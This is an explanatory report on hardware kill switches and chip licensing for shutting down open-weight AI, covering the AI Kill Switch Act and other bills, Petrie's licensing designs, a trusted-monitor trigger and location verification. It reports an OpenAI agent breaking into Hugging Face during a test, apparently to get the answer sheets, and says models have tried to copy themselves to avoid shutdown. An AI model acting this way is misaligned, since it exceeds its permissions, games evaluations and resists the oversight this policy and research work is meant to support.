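# Hardware kill switches as a way to shut down open-weight AI

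## Why a published model cannot be switched off by its maker

A hardware off-switch, which politicians and the press call a "kill switch", is a function inside a computer chip that lets someone other than the chip's owner stop the chip or slow it down. Some researchers propose off-switches as a way to shut down open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A company can turn off a model that it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot turn off the copies of a published model that other people have downloaded.

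### What a download contains

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each part of a neural network acts on the next. Developers find the weights by training. A program predicts the next word of a text, measures its error, changes every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Using the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and producing each token (a word or part of one) takes one pass of arithmetic through them.

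Training a model takes far more computation than running it. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, while generating one token takes about 2 × N. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as generating 45 trillion tokens with it. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training and needs only enough disk space to store them.

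Both activities usually run on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known are the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres. Each chip depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts it up and controls its basic functions. Most owners never change the firmware, which is one reason designers of off-switches are interested in it.

A typical download consists of the weight files, a short configuration file that describes the shape of the network, a vocabulary file for turning text into tokens and back, and a licence. The program that does the arithmetic usually comes from somewhere else, and several good ones are free. The size of the weight files in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 16 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes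 of memory on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU. Quantisation shrinks the files by storing each weight with fewer bits, which usually lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on that GPU.

### Why the copies stay out of reach

With a hosted service, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company working for it, and customers send and receive text. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that stopping such a model can be as simple as cutting the power to the servers or pulling out the network cable. The developer can also quickly cut off customers' access. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when a US export directive led it to disable two models for all customers worldwide; access returned on 1 July, according to James in *Bipartisan bill would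 require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy, which runs without contacting the developer, even on a machine with no internet connection. The developer can delete the original from the page where it posted it, which stops new downloads there but does not affect the copies people already have or those they pass on. It can also revoke the licence, a legal measure that is useful against a company with a registered address but not much use against an anonymous user abroad. Khawam (2026) states flatly in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that publication ends the developer's control.

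A developer cannot rely on a switch built into the download, because users can edit any check that runs in software on their own machines. The developer could ship a program that asks for permission over the internet before each session, but the user can delete the check or use a different program without one. The developer could also try to train the weights to stop working under some condition, such as a date passing, but the user can train them further, and on an isolated machine the model has only the date the user gives it. A reliable switch has to be somewhere the user cannot easily change.

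### The AI Kill Switch Act

Shutdown powers became a subject of debate in Washington in the summer of 2026, after an incident that did not depend on a downloaded model. In mid-July Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open-weight models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it combined a GPT model with another that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking to measure their ability. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that the models were trying to get the answer sheets for the test.

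On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the breach and cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. But the bill text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach probably affected the bill's timing more than its wording.

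The announcement refers to "developers", but the bill applies to operators. Its duties fall on a "covered entity", which must operate a covered AI system or a system that incorporates one, offer that technology to third parties "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and, together with its affiliates, have taken in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The technology is covered if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

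A covered entity would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of those four actions after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

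The $100 million test describes the model, and a downloaded copy passes it as easily as the original does. It is the holder of the copy who drops out:

- A private user or a university laboratory running a copy on its own machines offers it to nobody and earns nothing like the threshold. A separate clause exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use in any case.
- A company that runs a downloaded model purely for its own staff makes nothing available to a third party, so it falls outside the definition however large it is.
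- A small commercial host falls outside until its revenue from the model reaches $500 million.
- A large cloud company that sells access to somebody else's open model could be covered, and an order would end that service. Its customers could then move to a smaller host or run the weights themselves. Because the bill counts revenue from "such technology", a host that spreads its sales over dozens of open models might also stay below the line for each of them.
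- A developer that only publishes weights operates no service and draws no revenue from one. As the definition stands, it would escape unless officials decided that a download page is an "other similar mechanism", which would be a stretch.

The hardest case is a developer that both publishes a model's weights and sells hosted access to it on a large scale. It would be covered and would have to maintain the ability to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity". The text does not settle whether that phrase means the company's own service or the model wherever it runs. If it means the service, the duty is easy to meet but leaves every downloaded copy running. If it means the model wherever it runs, nobody could comply, and the rule would effectively ban companies of that size from publishing weights openly.

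The bill would require the Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must consider, among other factors, "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", so a future rule could treat open-weight models more strictly or more leniently. It could not cover personal, academic or non-commercial users, because the power to redefine is subject to the exemption for them. It might drop the requirement to run a service, and so cover a company that only publishes weights for commercial use, but an order to that company would still not stop the copies on other people's machines. The bill comes closest to addressing hardware in a provision on graduated responses, which mentions throttling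 the computing power allocated to a system and so assumes that an operator controls the allocation.

The bill may not cover the breach its sponsors cite. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill's definitions support the opposite reading, because they require red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers has plainly left one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a lawyer for the company would first argue that the breach falls under that phrase.

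### Other proposals and where they stand

In late November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before newly elected members take their seats in January.

In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked on 16 September for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, and a single objection is enough to defeat such a request. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that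 analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan study committee instead. Kennedy refused, saying that another study would mean more delay. The day before the request, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had counted three AI bills in play: Kennedy's, a proposal from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None had a timetable for a vote. Kennedy's design shows the same gap as Lieu's even more clearly, because a switch held by the company cannot stop a model that has left the company's hands.

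California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that asks experts to consider a shutoff but does not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Five days later the state named Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as advisers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists an emergency shutoff for frontier models (the most advanced ones) among the proposals under consideration, along with placing independent inspectors inside AI companies. The shutoff proposal would require companies to develop the shutoff, so for open-weight models it would face the same difficulty as the federal bills.

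Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported the British government's rejection of calls for a kill switch on 14 September. The line quoted in the title goes on to say that the superintelligences would come from the United States. The underlying point is about jurisdiction, since a switch in one country does not stop a system in another. This is especially true of published weights, which cross borders as easily as any other file.

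### Why the argument turns to chips

All of these proposals rely on giving an order to a company, but thousands of people, most of them unknown, may be running a widely copied model. Vermeer, who called a local cut-off technically trivial, told Hall that doing the same on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Defenders have to know where a system is running before they can isolate it, and nobody keeps a register of downloads that they could use to find out. Weights could also spread without being published if thieves stole them, and Semafor reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet to avoid being switched off.

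The basic case for acting on hardware is that every copy of a published model needs hardware to run. Copying a weight file costs almost nothing, and the copy is as good as the original, but each additional chip has to be manufactured, and a chip that one person is using at full capacity can't be used by anyone else. Because chips are physical objects, governments can count, inspect and tax them, and stop them at a border.

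AI chips also come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. The most advanced lithography machines used to make them come from one supplier, the Dutch company ASML. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory that the chips need. A rule for a handful of companies is far easier to enforce than a rule for everyone who can store a copy of a model. Khawam makes a similar argument about export controls, which he thinks can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

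Hardware also offers a way to stop owners from deleting a check. A manufacturer can build a chip that runs only firmware carrying the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key. The owner can still run any model or program, but cannot simply rewrite the firmware. Researchers call a function at this level a hardware-enabled mechanism if it helps enforce or verify a rule about how someone uses the chip. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a mechanism that would stop each data-centre chip unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

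The argument for hardware kill switches is stronger for training a model than for running one. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips in one place for weeks or months, which is hard to hide and impossible without the big suppliers. Running a copy of a finished model takes far less, sometimes only a gaming graphics card or a desktop computer, and quantisation keeps reducing the hardware needed. Chips already sold would lack the switch unless their makers could add it through a firmware update. A switch would also stop whatever the chip was running, whether a hospital's software or a dangerous model, unless another mechanism could distinguish between them.

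Proposals for using chips in this way follow three main routes:

- Location verification: the chip helps to prove roughly where it is, usually by how quickly it answers a signed message from a server at a known place.
- Usage licensing: the chip does a limited amount of work under a signed permission, then needs a new one to continue.
- Remote disablement: an outside party sends the chip a command that stops it or slows it down.

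## The case for AI chips that need a renewed licence to run

Usage licensing grew out of export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but officials had no reliable way to find out who held a chip after it reached its first buyer. In January 2024 two American think tanks proposed chips that would need continuing permission to work. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described a scheme called offline licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described "operating licenses". The researcher James Petrie credits both reports and has since developed the idea in two technical designs, one for the firmware of existing chips and one for the circuits of future ones.

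### Why permission should outlast the sale

Export controls apply when a chip is sold, so a smuggler has to get past them only once. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Registering a shell company takes days and a few thousand dollars, but exposing one can take investigators years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a larger network, since dismantled by the US Department of Justice, that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs under false shipping papers in about eight months.

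Under licensing, whoever holds a smuggled chip must persuade a regulator that an approved owner is still using it each time the licence runs out. If a surprise inspection finds chips missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them, and they stop working when their current licences run out, wherever they are. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents this as the scheme's main practical advantage.

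Licensing would also let a government act on something it learns after the chips are sold. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can develop bioweapons. By then the chips would be in data centres around the world, and a ban on new sales would not affect them. CNAS adds that a government could require the mechanism on all powerful AI chips and leave it idle until a danger appeared. New hardware features take years to reach the market, so a government that waited for the danger before requiring the mechanism would get it too late.

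RAND, CNAS and Petrie were mainly concerned with exported chips and the training of new models, but the argument also applies to published models. A regulator who withholds licences doesn't have to find the people who hold copies of a model, as long as the copies run on chips with the mechanism.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, uses this point to defend open models. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so downloaded weights are one of their few ways to get AI they control. Restricting publication would push their users towards foreign cloud services and unsupervised channels. Gomes would let the weights circulate and put safeguards in the hardware that runs them. But Gomes also describes free programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio, that run quantised models on consumer hardware, which the licensing proposals mostly don't cover. CNAS wants the mechanism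 primarily on data-centre chips, with limited versions on consumer GPUs only if export controls are extended to them.

The proposers think owners and chip companies would accept licensing, partly because a licence check can be fairly discreet. The meter has to count how much work the chip does, but it doesn't have to record what the work is, and nobody needs remote access to the machine. Petrie expects most owners to be large companies that can automate the paperwork. Manufacturers would gain customers they could not otherwise serve. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for hardware features that would limit the training of large models, and said that it could exempt chips with such features from export controls. CNAS wanted the government to go further and promise access to export markets in advance to firms that build in these features. The incentive depends on how strong the controls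 are, because a company that can already sell to a customer gains nothing by adding a lock.

Supporters also point to precedents. Apple's phones run only authorised applications, Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games rely on a security chip to catch cheats. In an interview on the CNAS website (2024), Fist compared controls in chips with the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests and make a test ban enforceable. The comparison supports chips that report on their use better than chips that stop working, because a seismometer can reveal an explosion to the other parties but cannot prevent it.

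### Licensing through a firmware update

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide any such scheme into three components: a licence that grants an amount of work, a meter that measures the work done, and a throttling action that stops or slows the chip when the licence is exhausted. Petrie's 2024 paper describes the simplest version that a manufacturer could deploy quickly. The licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's operations), the identity number of one chip and a serial number for the licence itself. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip then works as follows:

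1. On starting up, the chip verifies its own firmware and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It accepts the licence only if the identity number matches its own, the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, the allowance is a sensible figure (a negative one would fail), and the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and does no computation.
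4. If a licence passes, the chip first records the serial number as used, then adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The example licence in the paper allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU. Petrie prefers clock cycles to more refined measures because every chip can count them and they track time in use, which is easy to write into a regulation. The scheme is "offline" because the chip checks the licence without contacting anyone. The owner of machines with no internet connection could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and bring the licences to the machines on a storage device.

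The design depends on three hardware features, including firmware verification and rollback protection. Without firmware verification, an owner could load firmware that has no licence check. Verification alone isn't enough, because the manufacturer also signed the versions from before the check existed, and the chip would accept those as genuine. Rollback protection is a counter that can only go up and that records the oldest firmware version the chip may run. Once an update has raised the counter, the old firmware no longer starts.

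The remaining requirement is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner cannot easily rewrite. The chip stores its identity number there, so that one licence cannot be used on many chips, along with its record of used licences. If the record were in ordinary flash memory, an owner could reuse a licence indefinitely by saving a copy of the record before using the licence and restoring it afterwards. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny links in the chip that can be permanently burnt, but guesses that only tens or hundreds of them may be free. If a chip had 100 to spare and burnt one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the supply to cover five years. With fewer fuses, licences would have to last longer, which would make a shutdown slower. A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a random request each time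 it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it, an approach that Petrie made central to the later design.

Petrie thought that licensing could be deployed on existing chips with these features within about a year, with a proof of concept after roughly three months and a sturdier version after six. The evidence that any chip has these features comes from a product brief for a version of Nvidia's H100, which mentions firmware authentication and rollback protection. Petrie inferred from this that the H100 also has secure memory, since the minimum firmware version has to be stored somewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a few lines of marketing material. Petrie had no access to the chip's internal design and could not tell how much of the memory was free.

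An H100 can apparently block the wrong firmware, but it lacks a meter designed to resist tampering by its owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) states that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging or hardware-level oversight. It does have counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that engineers designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them.

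Firmware's great advantage is that it can reach chips already in use. A law could compel owners to install the update, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Petrie also suggests that owners who refuse could lose favourable treatment when they apply to buy more controlled chips. Owners could prove compliance through attestation, in which the chip signs a report of its firmware version. These measures work on a company that expects to buy more chips, but they have little effect on someone who already has enough hardware to run a downloaded model and wants to be left alone.

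### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In RAND's version, as Ansari reports it, a GPU whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal computational performance. This is gentler on an owner whose renewal arrives late, because the machine still responds and its operator can see what is wrong. The slowdown would also end serious training, because a run that takes three months at full speed would take 25 years.

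When a chip runs a finished model, the effect of a throttle depends on which part of the chip it slows. An H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its fastest version reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from memory. At 4 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model occupies 35 gigabytes. To write a single answer, the chip has to read all the weights for every token, so its memory speed limits it to about 96 tokens a second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so even at 1% of its arithmetic speed the chip could manage about 70 tokens a second, still far faster than anyone reads. Real rates would be lower in both cases, but a throttle on arithmetic alone would barely inconvenience one person running one copy. It would hurt a service with many simultaneous users, because the chip does arithmetic for many answers each time it reads a weight.

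A throttle meant to stop inference would therefore have to act on memory too. O'Gara and colleagues list memory transfers among what a chip could meter or restrict. In *The AI Kill Switch*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Malek (2026) used a GPU simulator to test the effect of cutting different parts of the memory system. Malek found that removing banks of shared memory, the small, fast store that a GPU's cores use for data in progress, effectively limited performance, and then designed a circuit that can cut the banks while the GPU is running.

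RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, a real case of licensed processor functions, which let buyers of some Xeon server processors pay to switch on accelerators already built into the chips, either permanently or according to use. But customers objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought, and Intel appears to have abandoned the programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. TechSpot reports that the supporting code was archived on 10 November 2025, five months before Ansari's taxonomy repeated the claim that the product was commercially viable. The precedent is not very encouraging about how buyers would receive RAND's scheme, since Intel's customers lost only an optional extra if they did not pay, while a lapsed RAND licence would take away 99% of the machine.

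### Licence checks built into the circuits

Firmware licensing relies on a few protected components, and an attacker who defeats one of them may defeat the whole scheme. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes to scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each one controls some minor but essential operation and performs it only with current permission. One block might do part of the chip's addition. Another might route packets of data, sending them left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. A few broken blocks are enough to spoil the chip's results, so an attacker would have to free most of them without damaging the logic they control. (Whether a determined owner could do so is a question for the section on tampering.)

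When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so its part of the chip does not work. Each block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, from electrical noise in a ring of logic gates. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to the authoriser. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with its private key, and that signature serves as the licence.

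The licence returns by the same route, which needs no special protection because the block accepts only licences with a valid signature. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. This key can only verify signatures, so an attacker who reads it out of the chip still cannot forge a licence. If the signature is valid for the current nonce, the block raises its allowance by a set amount and its part of the chip starts working. Each operation then lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls until a new nonce goes out and a new licence comes back.

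Each licence is valid for only one nonce, so an old licence can be reused only if the same nonce comes up again. The nonces are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> values. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one from an earlier licence at about 10<sup>-25</sup>, assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years. The paper's footnote puts the total at 36 trillion licences, but these assumptions give 3.65 trillion, so the chance is ten times smaller. The error does not affect the conclusion, since someone who could draw a billion new nonces every second would still expect to wait about three billion years for a match.

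The blocks take up very little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks also need to send little data. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data per round of licensing, which is consistent with a chip that has around 1,000 blocks; with 10,000 it would be about 160 kilobytes. For an isolated data centre, having any regular outgoing message is a bigger concern than the amount of data, since random-looking numbers would be a good place to hide stolen data.

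Petrie would also mix several kinds of block in the same chip, so that a flaw in one would not open the rest:

- Some blocks would do without the random-number generator, whose quality is hard to verify, and build each nonce from a block number and a counter. Each licence would permanently set one antifuse, the reverse of a fuse, and 2,000 of them would cover daily licences for five years.
- Others would replace the public key with a secret key that the block shares with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break the usual signature methods. These blocks do contain something worth stealing.
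- A last kind would use no cryptography. The block and the authoriser would share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to state the 50 of them that the nonce specifies.

Security blocks have to be part of a chip from the start. Companies would need years to design and manufacture such chips, and replacing the old ones would take more years. Engineers would have to place thousands of extra circuits on the chip, and a fault in the blocks could stop an honest owner's machine. In the firmware design, an update could replace the regulator's key, but a wired-in key fixes the choice of authoriser for the life of the chip. This makes it more important to decide carefully who holds the signing keys.

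### Waiting for permission or for a signal

Both of Petrie's designs are deadman's switches, which stop the chip when permission stops arriving. Railways have long used the same principle in the driver's cab, where letting go of a pedal or handle applies the brakes. Petrie rejects chips that run until they receive an "off" command, because nobody can reliably deliver that command to a chip in an unknown place if its owner has shielded it from radio signals and kept it off the internet. Isolating a chip that has a deadman's switch also blocks the permission it needs to keep running, so it stops sooner.

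For open-weight models, an "off" command would have the same weakness as a shutdown order to companies. Withholding licences avoids that weakness, but the regulator must decide in advance which chips to keep licensing, because ending all licences would also stop the chips that hospitals use.

Any interruption in the supply of licences would also stop the chips of honest owners. Petrie proposes making each licence last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection, send licences by satellite or carry them in by hand. However, a chip could then keep running for days after an order to shut it down. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips that depended on them would stop permanently, so Petrie wants backups kept in several places.

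*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), another Princeton undergraduate thesis, takes the opposite approach. A trusted monitor outside the GPU watches the AI system and sends a 64-byte trigger when the GPU should stop or slow down. A small circuit on the chip inspects data on its way to memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the model. When the circuit detects a trigger, it authenticates it with a stored secret key, checks a counter to reject repeats of old messages, and disables or throttles the processor. Authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a millionth of a second at ordinary GPU speeds, and the cryptographic circuit occupies less than a millionth of the GPU's area.

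Forzani also tried hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences. A language model represents the sentences' meanings as numbers, which encode the bytes of the message. But statistical analysis can still identify the sentences as unnatural, and the program that decodes them leaves a recognisable pattern of activity on the chip.

Forzani's design guards against the AI model, on a machine whose operator wants to be able to stop it, so an immediate trigger is better than a licence with days left on it. Petrie's guards against the chip's owner, who can unplug the network cable so that the trigger never arrives. Someone running a forbidden copy of a published model is the kind of opponent Petrie has in mind. A data centre could sensibly use both, with a trigger for its own emergencies and a licence in case someone steals the chips.

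### Training, inference or both

Petrie's 2024 paper aims to prevent the unregulated training of frontier models. O'Gara and colleagues also want hardware mechanisms to focus on the few developers that train with very large numbers of chips, sometimes more than 100,000. But a meter that counts clock cycles runs down whatever the chip is doing, so a chip without a licence cannot run a finished model either. The security blocks control operations that every program needs, so they can also stop both training and inference.

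Other mechanisms would affect training much more than running a model. Bandwidth bottlenecking, as CNAS calls it, would limit how many chips could exchange data at high speed. That would obstruct a training run across thousands of GPUs, but a downloaded model that fits on one GPU would run as before.

Petrie's design stops all computation, but it may still be poorly suited to stopping inference because its main security goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The switch meets that goal even if a skilled attacker can unlock a chip in a month, since nobody could then assemble enough chips to train a frontier model. But someone who wants to run a downloaded model may need only one chip, or eight, and could tolerate spending a month on each.

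*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a scheme for controlling models in use directly. An online process periodically sets how much an AI agent may do and issues a signed licence with a budget and an expiry date. The device enforces the licence offline, under a hard limit fixed in the hardware. It deducts from the budget with each inference and halts when the budget runs out or the licence expires. But the scheme is voluntary for the people deploying agents, and someone running an open model against a regulator's wishes would not opt in.

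Petrie also suggests that future licences could permit computation only with particular weights. Such licences would be an awkward way to switch off one open-weight model and spare the rest. The chip would have to recognise the weights, presumably by a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A list of forbidden models would therefore miss any copy that its user had altered even slightly. A list of permitted models would block those copies, but it would also block every harmless adaptation that the authoriser had not yet approved, and the freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons people want its weights.

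### What exists today

No AI chip on sale needs a renewed licence from a regulator to run. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) still described CNAS's licensed chip as a proposal, alongside monitoring software that AI companies already use. Many of the components exist separately, but the hard part is combining them into something that withstands a hostile owner.

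In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated each on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a bare concept) to 9 (a proven system). Mechanisms rated "currently deployable" are at levels 7 to 9, and "near-term" ones (levels 4 to 6) still need engineering but no fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" (levels 2 and 3) are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are at level 1. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

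| Component or design | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and remote attestation on AI chips | Products, including Nvidia's H100 | Near-term as a basis for licensing |
| Usage meters | Counters in current GPUs, built for debugging | Requires R&D as on-chip metering for governance |
| Licences that the hardware enforces | Paper designs from RAND, CNAS and Petrie | Requires R&D |
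| Embedded security blocks | Paper design; the signature circuits and random-number generators exist separately | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Forzani's trigger, in simulation-ready circuit code for two small GPU designs | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

In their Princeton theses, Forzani and Malek went beyond written proposals and wrote their circuits in register-transfer-level code, which engineers simulate and later turn into silicon. Neither thesis reports a manufactured chip, and Forzani's platforms, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, are far simpler than a data-centre GPU.

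The closest thing to a physical prototype comes from a related design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). It places a separate processor in a secure enclosure with the AI chip to check the chip's activity against agreed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes versions ranging from software changes to custom hardware, some of which permanently disable the chip if they detect tampering. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, the same month flexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding. The article describes the technology as not ready for deployment and reports that no flexHEG projects were active when it was published.

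Petrie's one-year estimate for firmware licensing dates from April 2024, but two years later Ansari still placed hardware-enforced licensing in the research stage. This suggests that the obstacle was never only technical, though the estimate could still be right, since it assumed that a chip company would do the work. CNAS estimated that a hardened version would take leading firms 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites a further four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms began in January 2027, such chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

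## The case for checking where chips are without disabling them

Licensed chips have only been proposed, but Congress is close to requiring a weaker measure that would let regulators find out where an exported AI chip is without being able to disable it. The Chip Security Act would require this for advanced chips sold abroad, and its supporters want it to combat smuggling. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in its fact sheet *The Chip Security Act* that it doesn't want those things either.

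The bill concerns open-weight models only indirectly. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), which also endorses the bill, argues that smuggled American chips power models developed by Chinese companies, some of which publish their weights. Less smuggling might slow the training of future open models, but it would not affect the ones people have already downloaded. The bill matters to the kill-switch debate mainly because a record of where AI chips are would help anyone who later wanted to shut some of them down.

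### How many chips smugglers move

In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave two reasons why AI chips are easy to smuggle. American companies design most of them but have them made abroad, so US police have few chances to intercept a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of those sales. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

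Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled in total. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Smuggling therefore appears to have more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the two estimates may use different methods, which could explain the difference.

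Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers at CNAS and the research group Epoch AI have built statistical models to estimate the rest, but the results depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half goes undetected, and ten times the known amount if 90% does. Feldgoise said that nobody can tell which is closer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

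### How a quick reply limits distance

The method that most supporters have in mind is ping-based location verification. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be nearby. A check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that only it holds, and sends the signature back.
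3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
4. The server multiplies the elapsed time by the speed of the signal and halves the result, because the signal had to go there and back. The chip cannot be further away than that.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km.

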